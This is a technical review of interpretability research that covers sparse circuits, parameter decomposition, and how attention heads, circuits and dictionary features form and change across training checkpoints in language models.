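To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. For each task, they learned a mask that keeps or removes each neuron, attention channel, and point where a layer reads or writes a residual channel. Removed parts are fixed at their average value on the training text (mean ablation). They trained the mask to reduce both the task loss and the number of parts kept, and looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86 per cent.

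The mask is the same for every prompt in the task. In a post of the same title, Gao (leogao, 2025) calls the circuits "global rather than datapoint dependent". In the terms used earlier, each is a circuit for one task.

### Closing a string and counting brackets

In Python, a string that opens with a double quote has to close with one, and the same goes for single quotes. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

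1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quote of either kind. Another has a positive activation on a double quote and a negative one on a single quote.
2. A later attention head uses the quote detector as its key. Its query at the last position is constant, so it attends to the opening quote.
3. The head copies the quote type from there to the last position, where a positive value promotes a double quote and a negative value promotes a single one.

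The two neurons and the head's channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit. Gao and colleagues think someone could work out this circuit without using prompts from the task. They are less hopeful about a circuit that determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, whose six channels have 283 connections.

The bracket circuit is nevertheless the best evidence that the method can find real mechanisms. One head spreads its attention evenly over the preceding tokens, so it computes the average of an "opening bracket" signal. Another head turns this average into a yes-or-no decision about whether the list is nested. In an invented example, if the signal is 1 on an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2. Two among 50 give only 0.04, which is less than the 0.1 from a single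 bracket among 10. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones.

The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models (with ordinary, mostly nonzero weights) of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment also made the sparse model close a flat list twice. The researchers had predicted these errors from the circuit, and the test inputs differed from those used for pruning. These results therefore support the circuit explanation much more strongly than a low loss on the original task would.

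Circuits in a sparse model were, on average across the tasks, about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary training text. Reducing the number of nonzero weights while keeping the model's total size the same makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions. But the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, and the researchers doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable dense ones.

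These circuits explain newly trained sparse models. To connect them to an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. In part of the training, one model runs up to some layer, a bridge translates its activations, and the other model finishes the computation. The resulting output is trained to match the dense model's.

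The researchers then changed the quote-type channel in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense one. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit, to a channel for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a smaller effect. The bridges therefore gave directions that influence the dense model's answers, but these tests don't show that the dense model uses the same circuits as the sparse one.

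### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori used two-layer models trained on simple stories to check whether pruned circuits work in the same way as the full model. The main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one for matching a pronoun to a name and for a simplified version of indirect object identification, and two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits for telling questions from statements. The circuits also looked interpretable.

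Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, where the next word should be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". A circuit of about 30 nodes predicted the correct word more than 95 per cent of the time, while the real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so pruning probably assembled a new mechanism from the available parts.

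Circuits for the real tasks also differed from the full model. In one pronoun circuit, a head that normally attends to the name attended equally to every position. The circuit still worked because it kept only value channels that are active on names, so the other positions contributed almost nothing. Some nodes also changed function. One had negative activations on female names in the circuit but positive ones on male names in the full model.

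The clearest failure came from prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him". The two people in the pruning prompts always had opposite genders, so a circuit could find the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of the circuits from those 77 runs gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts.

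Normalisation partly explains why such small circuits can work. Removing nodes shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation step scales up whatever remains, so a few weak contributions can produce a large logit. When Drori held the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another, so holding the scale constant doesn't solve the problem.

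Drori also removed nodes by setting them to zero, because this gave smaller circuits than mean ablation. Drori now thinks mean ablation might have been more faithful, although the pronoun circuit would have needed about 100 nodes with it. The quote circuit may therefore be right, and the predictions from the bracket circuit did hold in the full model. Drori blames the pruning procedure, not sparse training. But the 16-fold reduction in circuit size also depends on that procedure and may not hold under a stricter one.

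### Making attention sparse after training

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* starts with existing models, GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, and trains them further. The method adds a gate between every pair of positions in each attention head. The gate from position i to position j opens with probability σ(q_iᵀk_j), where q_i and k_j are the query and key and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A closed gate blocks all information between the two positions. Training solves the problem

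minimise Σ σ(q_iᵀk_j), subject to loss ≤ τ

where the sum is the expected number of open gates and τ is a limit close to the original model's loss. While the loss stays below the limit, training presses harder to close gates, and it relaxes when the loss goes above it.

With a loss limit of 3.50 nats for GPT-2 (originally 3.48), only 0.22 per cent of the gates opened on average. For OLMo, with a limit of 2.29 nats (originally 2.25), the average was 0.44 per cent. At this rate, a typical GPT-2 head moved no information to most positions in the 64-token sequences used in the experiments.

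The resulting circuits are smaller. On a task that requires copying a letter from earlier in the prompt, nine heads accounted for 90 per cent of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, while the original needed 61. The researchers also trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and compared ten attribution graphs. Besides the 3.4-fold cut in heads mentioned earlier, the sparse version needed 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs (the individual links between positions within a head) to account for 90 per cent of the attention effects behind an average edge. Skipping closed gates, which have no effect, cut the time to analyse a graph from hours to minutes.

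For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", features for "large" connect directly to the answer, "small". In the sparse model, five heads carry 80 per cent of this effect, compared with more than 40 in the original. With so few heads, the researchers could examine what directs each one, and they found that the keys depend on features for both "opposite" and "large".

This method makes individual traces much simpler, but the gates depend on the prompt and the weights remain dense, so the model isn't reduced to a few fixed connections. The method also explains a new model rather than the original, though the new one predicts text almost as well. The results show that GPT-2 can work with far less attention, but not that the original model copied letters with the same nine heads or that the other 52 were redundant.

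### Transcoders with few connections

Another approach leaves the model alone and limits the connections between dictionary features. Drori tried this in *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* (2025), using cross-layer transcoders for the MLP layers and sparse autoencoders for the outputs of the attention layers. Each virtual weight V_st has a mask M_st, which is either 0 or 1. Leaving out the details of attention, the activation of feature t is

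a_t = f(Σ_s M_st V_st a_s)

where f is the dictionary's activation function. Training learns the mask and the dictionaries together, with a penalty on the number of connections.

Each training step runs the dictionaries once on the model's real activations and once with each layer's features receiving only what earlier features send through the masked connections. Both runs are trained to reconstruct the model's activations, and the first helps keep the second close to the original model's mechanisms. Because the mask depends on how well the features work together, it can keep an inhibitory connection that coactivation scores would miss.

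In the first results, from the six-layer Pythia-70M, reconstruction improved as Drori allowed more connections but remained poor even with all of them, because each layer passes its errors on to the next. Many features never activated. In a run with about 100 connections for a typical feature, many features and connections made sense, such as a feature for capitalised words after "of". Drori doubted that they were more informative than the largest virtual weights in an ordinary dictionary but hadn't compared them.

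Masking, like filtering, can't create better units. If the dictionary has separate features for elephants, lizards and cats but none for animals, a later feature that depends on animals in general may need hundreds of connections.

This method is meant to explain an existing model, but it does so through a substitute that uses the original's attention patterns. Like other cross-layer transcoders, the substitute may leave out intermediate steps.

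### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition works directly on an existing model's weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed splitting the weights into components that add up to the original. The aim is for each component to be as simple as possible and for the model to need as few as possible on any one input. The paper's method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used gradients to estimate which components mattered on an input, then kept the top k and trained them to reproduce the model's output. But each component took as much memory as the whole model, gradients can be poor estimates of importance, and the method worked only if researchers chose k well.

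Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these large components with much smaller ones. They write each weight matrix as

W ≈ U_1V_1ᵀ + U_2V_2ᵀ + … + U_CV_Cᵀ

Each term is a subcomponent that reads the incoming vector along one direction, V_c, and writes along another, U_c. The subcomponents can outnumber the matrix's dimensions, which allows for superposition.

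For every input, a small network predicts each subcomponent's causal importance g_c, a number from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can end up at any strength from none to full. The main terms in the loss are

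‖W − Σ_c U_cV_cᵀ‖² + β_1 · D + β_2 · Σ_c |g_c|^p

where D measures how much the masks change the model's output, and β_1, β_2 and p are constants. The three terms make the subcomponents add up to the original weights, preserve the output, and keep as few subcomponents important as possible.

The random masks expose subcomponents that cancel each other out. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both would seem unnecessary in a test that only removes them together. But with masks of 0.9 and 0.2, they add 2.7 − 0.6 = 2.1 to the logit. To keep the output stable, training has to mark both as important. A commenter on Drori's replication, who works on parameter decomposition, suspects that pruned circuits exploit such cancellations and recommends testing the circuits in a similar way.

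The method worked well on small networks whose mechanisms are known. In one network, which stores five features in two dimensions, only five of the 20 available subcomponents had a substantial size, one for each feature. Their lengths were within 1 per cent of the correct values on average, whereas the attribution-based method had made them about 10 per cent too short. When the researchers inserted a two-dimensional identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, the new method split it into two subcomponents. A transcoder could have kept dividing it into ever more specialised features.

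A harder example is a network that computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. The stochastic method split the neurons' input matrix into 100 parts, one for each function, but kept their output matrix whole. The attribution-based method had split both matrices into about 100 parts. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the difference to a poor choice of k in the attribution-based method, though they didn't know the correct decomposition in advance. The stochastic method also splits the output matrix if the penalty on importance is too high, but reconstruction then gets worse, which suggests that the matrix is better treated as a single unit.

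### From toy networks to a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduces the latest version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Random masks may miss the most damaging combinations, so VPD also searches for masks that change the output as much as possible. It adds a penalty on subcomponents that are important on many tokens, to discourage any one of them from combining unrelated functions.

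The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out its embeddings. They provided 38,912 subcomponents, but the decomposition used only about 10,000, with an average of 205 important at each token position. The number used barely changed when they provided between half and four times as many. The transcoders they tested for comparison used more features when given larger dictionaries.

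| Subcomponents used | Loss (nats) | Equivalent share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column shows how much of its training compute the original model had used when it reached the same loss. With only the subcomponents marked as important, the model therefore has a loss as high as the original's was early in training.

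Adversarial masks do more damage. After 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions is 0.83, and after 160 steps it is 25, compared with 67 when all the weight matrices are removed. The supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore can't be removed in every combination. However, the researchers don't consider complete robustness desirable, and an unrestricted search can break a correct explanation by exploiting random noise.

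VPD reached a lower loss than transcoders with a similar number of active parts when the researchers trained each method in its usual way. This clear advantage disappeared when they trained the methods on the same objectives. In a post also titled *Interpreting language model parameters*, the researchers call the approach "more-or-less ready" for use on larger models, but the published results cover only this small model.

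Some evidence suggests that the subcomponents are useful for changing the model. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, an exploratory hackathon project, trained the same model further by adjusting only selected subcomponents. Performance improved when the project switched to the one subcomponent whose description mentioned only German.

### Fixed connections in attention, local ones elsewhere

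VPD also decomposes attention, which transcoders leave out. As in QK attributions, each pair of units, here subcomponents, contributes a separate term to a head's attention score. The strength of the connection between query subcomponent c and key subcomponent c′ is

U_Q,cᵀ U_K,c′

This number is the same on every prompt, apart from an adjustment for the distance between the two positions. In the model's second attention layer, the query matrix uses 15 subcomponents and the key matrix uses 48, so each head has only 720 pairs.

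Some of these pairs are easy to interpret. One query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". Its strongest connections are to key subcomponents for "it" and "there", so together they detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are", though they sometimes link a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Another pair directs attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing its query subcomponent greatly reduced that attention, while removing others had little effect. Researchers can therefore read fixed connections between a few units within this layer of an existing model.

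*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses attribution graphs to follow a computation through several layers. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Ordinary pruning leaves six subcomponents in two paths. One path carries the association between "princess" and women to the next position, and the other responds to "lost" by promoting pronouns. When only these six subcomponents are kept, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895. They also predict "her" after "The lady lost".

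The small graph fails the adversarial test. Partly restoring the other subcomponents in the most damaging combination reduces the probability of "her" to less than 0.0005. The graph's six subcomponents are enough to promote "her", but they don't suppress the other answers that the rest of the model would promote. Pruning with adversarial masks leaves 150 subcomponents, and the most damaging combination then reduces the probability only to 0.443. Of the 150, 95 also appear at the same positions in the graph for "The prince lost his crown".

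Each edge in these graphs is a gradient measured on one prompt, multiplied by the source's activation and importance. Because the model's layers are nonlinear, an edge's strength can change from one prompt to another. The subcomponents are fixed parts of the model, but the researchers have not yet found a general description of how subcomponents in different layers interact.

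## Circuits followed across training checkpoints

Attribution graphs, virtual weights and parameter decompositions all describe a model's weights after training. They can show how the model produces an answer, but some researchers argue that they leave out why it works that way and can mislead people about what its parts are for.

Naomi Saphra made this argument by analogy with evolution in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). A structure in a trained network may be a leftover from early training, like the human tailbone, a side effect with no function, or something the network needed only as a step towards a different structure. For example, image classifiers often have neurons that look essential because they respond strongly to one class, such as cats. But Saphra told Quanta Magazine that networks perform better when researchers prevent such neurons from forming. Biderman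 and colleagues cite work by Ranadive and colleagues that explains these neurons as remnants of early training. Removing one from a finished network can show whether the network uses it now, but not whether training would have gone better without it.

An obvious objection to studying training is that people use finished models and have to explain those. Someone investigating a harmful answer needs to know what the model's weights did on that prompt, which an attention head's history doesn't show. Biderman and colleagues accept that explaining single answers is useful, for example for compliance, and that developers often need quick fixes for harmful behaviour. They want research on training to supplement those fixes, because they think failures such as jailbreaks keep returning when developers only patch models after training. Saphra also concedes that showing that a neuron responds to some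 property doesn't require a training history, and that causal claims require interventions as well as observation.

Most of the evidence comes from small or open models because companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints, and outsiders can almost never compare several training runs of a large model.

### Comparing checkpoints

Each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints. Eleven come from the first 512 training steps, and the rest are 1,000 steps apart, up to 300 billion tokens. To follow a circuit, researchers run the same analysis at many of these checkpoints and compare the results.

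One way to follow circuits across training checkpoints is to score every attention head for a known behaviour. This takes little compute but finds only behaviours that someone has already described. The other way is to rerun a circuit search at each checkpoint. This finds the heads that matter for a task, whatever those heads do, but it takes more compute, and the circuits mean little at early checkpoints, where the model can't yet do the task.

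Attention heads are easy to follow across checkpoints because each keeps the same layer and index, even if its function changes. Dictionary features have no fixed place in the architecture, so researchers match them across checkpoints with tools such as crosscoders.

The checkpoint from before training is a useful control, because if an analysis finds the same structure before and after training, the model didn't learn that structure. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders give plausible interpretations even of networks with random weights.

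### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If B followed A before, the head raises the logit of B when A appears again. This normally takes two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer records at each position which token came just before it. From the second A, the induction head attends to the position marked "the previous token was A", which holds B, and copies B.

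Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed induction heads through the training of 34 transformers. They ran the models on repeated sequences of random tokens and scored each head by how much it attended to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence. They also measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to improve predictions, by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. This difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed about the same. Induction heads formed during the same period, when the loss curve also had a small bump. One-layer models, which can't form the two-layer circuit, showed none of these changes.

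The models' predictions changed as expected. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" after it had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Timing alone can't show that induction heads cause the improvement. At that point the models may have learned to combine heads across layers in general, which would help with induction and with other uses of context. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture to make induction easier. In their "smeared key" models, the key at position j becomes

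k′_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

where α is a number that each head learns and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. If σ(α) is 0, the key at each position is simply the previous token's key. In the sequence A B … A, the query from the second A then matches the position of B, so one head can do the whole job. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before.

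This is much better evidence than the timing, because changing when the circuit formed also changed when the ability appeared. But smeared keys give every head information about pairs of neighbouring tokens, which could also help in other ways. In small models without MLP layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on their largest models, and they had only 15 checkpoints for those models.

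The mechanism may also change after the window while the score stays constant. Biderman and colleagues cite later evidence that models rely less on induction heads for a task once they have memorised it in their weights.

### Gradual parts and abrupt change

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied why the change is so sudden. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences with two labelled images and a third image from one of the same two classes. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the model had to find the right one in the context. For a long time it divided its probability between the two labels and was right half the time. Then its accuracy rose abruptly to almost 100 per cent.

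Using a method they call clamping, the researchers held some activations throughout training at the values a working circuit would produce, so the network had to learn only the remaining steps. This separated the circuit into three parts: passing on the previous token, matching the query to the right position, and copying the label there to the output. When they supplied the first two parts, the network smoothly learned to copy, without a plateau. When they supplied everything except the matching, it learned to match fairly smoothly too. The long plateau and sudden drop in loss appeared when the network had to learn all three parts together.

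A simplified version of their toy model shows why. Suppose a network has to learn three numbers whose product is 1, with the loss

loss = ½(1 − abc)²

Gradient descent changes a at a rate proportional to (1 − abc) · bc. This rate is about 0.01 when all three numbers are 0.1, and about 0.22, over 20 times higher, when they reach 0.5. Each part therefore learns slowly while the others are weak, and they all speed up together. If b and c are already 1 and a starts at 0.1, the rate for a starts at 0.9 and falls steadily, so there is no plateau.

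This account also explains why adding image classes or labels delayed the sudden improvement. With more classes, the network took longer to learn the matching but not the copying, while with more labels it took longer to learn the copying but not the matching.

The finished network had several induction heads whose functions overlapped. The strongest could reach about 98 per cent accuracy alone, but the others did about as well without it. A test that removes one head at a time would therefore miss most of what these heads can do. Singh and colleagues could also train the network with only one head in the second layer, though it learned more slowly. The networks were small, the task was artificial, and the researchers had to understand the circuit before they could clamp its parts.

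A sudden change can also come from the choice of measurement, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023. If a model has to get ten tokens right to score a point, raising its accuracy on each token from 80 to 95 per cent raises its chance of scoring from 11 to 60 per cent, assuming the errors are independent. The choice of measurement can't explain every case, because researchers also see sharp changes in continuous measures such as the loss.

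Grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022, is the classic example of gradual change underlying a sudden one. They trained small networks on tasks such as modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock (9 + 5 = 2). The networks soon got the training sums right but did little better than chance on new ones. Much later in training, they abruptly began to get the new sums right too.

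Nanda and colleagues found that a trained network did this using trigonometric identities, in effect treating numbers as angles and adding the angles. They then measured how far this mechanism had developed at earlier checkpoints. It had grown gradually during the plateau, while the network still relied on memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped once the mechanism was in place and the network discarded the memorised answers. A measurement like this, which tracks a mechanism before the behaviour changes, is called a progress measure.

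Varma and colleagues explained grokking as competition between two mechanisms, one that memorises the training data and one that generalises. Training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours whichever is more efficient. From this they correctly predicted that a network that had learned to generalise could lose that ability again. But grokking experiments use small datasets that the network sees many times, unlike language-model training, and nobody has shown that their quantitative results apply to language models.

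### The heads change while the algorithm stays

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, repeated a circuit search at checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each of four simple tasks, including indirect object identification, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance. Models of different sizes generally learned a task after similar amounts of text, and the relevant attention heads appeared at about the same time. Beyond a certain size, larger models learned no faster. For example, the 12-billion-parameter model learned indirect object identification at about the same pace as the 160-million-parameter model.

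The heads didn't always keep their functions, though performance on the tasks stayed stable. After about 4 billion training tokens, head 6 in layer 4 of Pythia-160M began copying the right name to the end of the sentence, but it suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Another head, which predicted the next item in a series such as "Thursday, Friday", lost this function near the end of training, just as a head in a later layer became better at it.

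To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues first worked out the finished model's method. When a sentence mentions John and Mary and then has John give someone a drink, the method is as follows:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Other heads use this to steer attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy "Mary", while copy-suppression heads lower the score for "John".

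At each checkpoint, they then measured how much of the relevant effect came from the expected heads. For example, if removing all the earlier inputs to the name movers reduces the model's preference for "Mary" by 4, and removing only the inputs from the heads in step 2 reduces it by 3, those heads account for 75 per cent of the effect. The shares were mostly above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step. They stayed steady once the circuit had formed, even as individual heads changed.

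The result is good evidence that this algorithm persists, but only for one task, tested on 70 prompts. The check starts from the finished model's algorithm, so it could miss an additional mechanism that a model used for part of training. It also averages over prompts, although Franco and colleagues found that circuits in the same model vary with the prompt's wording. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks, which allow more algorithms, may behave differently.

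Biderman and colleagues conclude that a scientific theory should describe mechanisms at a level that stays the same across models and checkpoints, rather than by particular neurons. That makes sense for a general theory, but someone editing one deployed model still has to know which heads carry out the mechanism in that model.

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, found even more turnover among induction heads in three larger models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Xu scored every head separately at up to ten checkpoints, instead of following only the heads that mattered at the end. Induction heads appeared within the first 2 per cent or so of training, but only about a third of the heads in the earliest and final sets combined were in both. These sets are very small, so the figure is rough. In OLMo, the sets differ because heads joined later, and none dropped out. In OLMoE,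 the two strongest early heads lost the induction pattern almost completely.

Some heads that lost the pattern still contributed to the task. Xu removed individual heads from the finished OLMoE and measured its accuracy at completing repeated random sequences:

| Head | Induction score over training | Final function | Change in accuracy when removed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, head 1 | 156 → 1 | Finds earlier copies of the current token | −3.1 |
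| Layer 10, head 2 | 59 → 20 | Attends mostly to the first token | −0.3 |
| Layer 3, head 15 | Never above 1 | Finds earlier copies of the current token | −3.2 |

The score compares a head's attention to the correct token with the attention that token would get if the head spread its attention evenly. Finding an earlier copy of the current token is a step in induction, so the head in layer 6 had switched to a different step of the same process. The head in layer 10 no longer helped because it had become an attention sink, a head that attends mainly to the first token regardless of the text. A score for one attention pattern can therefore suggest that a head has left a circuit when, like the head in layer 6, it has only changed its role in the circuit.

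The finished models completed only 4 to 5 per cent of these artificial sequences correctly, so a loss of 3 percentage points is large in relative terms but easy to confuse with noise. Xu also removed random heads from the same layers for comparison, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But each model comes from a single training run, and different heads might perform these functions in another run.

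Xu's results also separate the formation of induction heads from the rise of attention sinks, two changes that researchers sometimes treat as one. In OLMo, induction heads had formed by 23 billion tokens, but attention sinks didn't make up half of all heads until 264 billion. The share of attention sinks jumped from 7 to 70 per cent between two neighbouring checkpoints 147 billion tokens apart, so the data can't show how sudden the change was.

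### New heads in post-training

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further, in a stage called post-training. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) compared circuits before, during and after post-training in models that write out their reasoning. They studied two methods, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers.

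They searched for a circuit every 100 training steps and counted a head as new if it was in that checkpoint's circuit but not in the original model's. Fine-tuning added many new heads to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's circuit. About half had appeared by step 100, and most remained to the end. GRPO added fewer, and they appeared and disappeared as the reward rose and fell. The contrast was weaker in Llama 3.2, where GRPO also added many heads.

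It is less clear that these heads produce the better reasoning. Park and colleagues switched off groups of roughly five to ten heads in two models trained on solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, then tested them on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition:

| Heads switched off | 1.5B model (% correct) | 7B model (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 40.0 |
| New reasoning heads | 26.6 | 53.3 |
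| Heads found only in the original model's circuit | 30.0 | 53.3 |
| Heads for trivia questions | 0.0 | 50.0 |

On the 30-question test, the smaller model got one fewer answer right without its new reasoning heads, while the larger one got four more right. Switching off trivia heads lowered the smaller model's score far more than switching off its reasoning heads, so a drop in score doesn't show that a head is specialised for reasoning. In a separate test on the fine-tuned Qwen models, removing about ten new heads brought most scores close to zero, but that doesn't show the heads are specialised for reasoning either.

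The circuit includes only the highest-scoring connections, so a head can count as new after a small change that takes it over the cut-off. The comparison also uses different text for the original and reasoning models, taken from the way each begins its answers, so some of the difference may reflect the text instead of a new mechanism. The experiments show that the measured circuits change differently under the two methods, but they don't establish that post-training builds dedicated reasoning heads.

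### Warnings found after the event

If a mechanism forms before the behaviour it supports, developers might be able to detect a dangerous ability before it appears in tests. Xu found a possible signal of this kind. For each head, Xu measured the variety of its outputs across 2,000 sequences with a participation ratio:

PR = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

where p_i is the share of the outputs' total squared size that lies along direction i. If the outputs are spread equally over four directions, the ratio is 4. In the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B, the ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 by 0.5 billion tokens. The induction score was still low at 1.1 billion and had passed the threshold by the next checkpoint, at 6.3 billion.

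Xu chose this head because it was an induction head at the end of training. At 0.5 billion tokens, a researcher wouldn't have known which head to watch or what it was going to do. The ratio also rises in heads that become attention sinks, so a rise can be a sign that a head is specialising, but not of which function it will have.

Most evidence for early warnings is retrospective. Researchers analyse a finished mechanism, design a measurement for it, and then find that the measurement changed early. They derived the progress measures for grokking from the finished algorithm, and they have mostly matched changes in the local learning coefficient to events they already knew about. To test whether a signal can forecast a change, researchers would need to specify the signal and its threshold before a new training run, then count false alarms as well as successes.

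Intervening during training can show that an early structure matters for a later ability. Angelica Chen, Saphra and colleagues found that masked language models, which fill in missing words, suddenly developed attention patterns that followed sentence structure just before they improved at difficult grammar. When the researchers suppressed these patterns, the improvement came later. This supports a causal link, but it doesn't show that someone seeing the patterns for the first time could have predicted the improvement.

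Forecasts of what a model will learn have so far relied more on behaviour than on circuits. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models to predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Biderman and colleagues describe earlier attempts to predict, before a large model had finished training, which passages it would memorise. Partly trained copies of the model gave better predictions than smaller, fully trained models, but neither was reliable enough, and the problem remains open.

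## Features followed across training checkpoints

Unlike attention heads, dictionary features have no fixed place in the model. Feature 500 in a dictionary for step 10,000 does not correspond to feature 500 in a dictionary for step 20,000. To find out when the ends-in-5 feature formed, researchers must first identify it at every checkpoint.

One way to follow features across checkpoints is to train a separate dictionary for each checkpoint and match features that point in similar directions, though dictionaries can differ even when the model is the same.

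### How much dictionaries differ on one model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries on the same model and data, changing only the random seed for the initial weights. Dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of their features across seeds. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

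Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often individual features recur across dictionaries. They trained 96 dictionaries, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2, and counted two features as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75 per cent of the other dictionaries. Many features recurred in nearly all of them, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. The average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, but the two studies used different models and dictionary sizes.

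Even a 75 per cent match rate makes checkpoints hard to compare. If a quarter of features have no match when the model hasn't changed, a missing match at a later checkpoint is weak evidence that the model has lost that feature.

The unstable features matter less to the model, though. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of stable features, then groups of unstable ones. They made the unstable groups four times as large because unstable features are active less often. Removing the unstable features still had a much smaller effect on the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Descriptions of unstable features also tended to be more superficial. About 39 per cent mentioned a substring, compared with 11 per cent for stable features.

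The unstable features don't recur individually, but together they span much the same part of the activation space in each dictionary, so they aren't simply noise. For example, one dictionary might represent a three-dimensional region with three perpendicular features, while another has a feature pointing midway between them. That feature's cosine similarity with each of the three is 1/√3, or about 0.58, which is too low to count as a match, although both dictionaries cover the same region. A missing feature can therefore mean that the dictionary represents the same information along different axes.

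### Passing a dictionary from one checkpoint to the next

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reduces this arbitrariness with a method called SAE-Track, which trains a sparse autoencoder on the first checkpoint and then starts each later autoencoder from the weights of the previous one. Feature 500, for example, then keeps its number, so researchers can compare the text that activates it at different checkpoints. In the main example, on a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the first autoencoder needed 300 million tokens of training and each later one needed 15 million or fewer.

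The justification is that one training step changes the activations only slightly. If the learning rate is η, the gradient is no larger than G, and the activations change by at most L times the change in the weights, then one step moves the activations by at most ηLG. But most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the bound on the change between them is 1,000 times larger.

Some features responded to one particular token from the start, such as "century". Others developed more slowly and responded to a concept. For example, one feature for user authentication activated on both "authentication" and "getRole()". Features could also become narrower. One initially responded to "firm" in every sense, including "a firm threat", but by the end of training it responded only to "firm" meaning a company.

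To measure how gradually a feature forms, Xu and colleagues take the 25 or so examples that activate it most at the final checkpoint. At every checkpoint they then compute

progress = average similarity of the model's activations on these examples − average similarity on random examples

For most concept features, this rose smoothly. The examples come from the finished model, so this is another retrospective measure.

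The directions of many features kept changing after their meanings had settled. Some of this drift could come from the dictionary, because retraining can move its vectors even if the model stays the same. As a control, the researchers started with the dictionary from the final checkpoint and retrained it on each earlier checkpoint in turn. The overall pattern of formation and alignment was similar, so that pattern doesn't depend on the order in which they trained the dictionaries.

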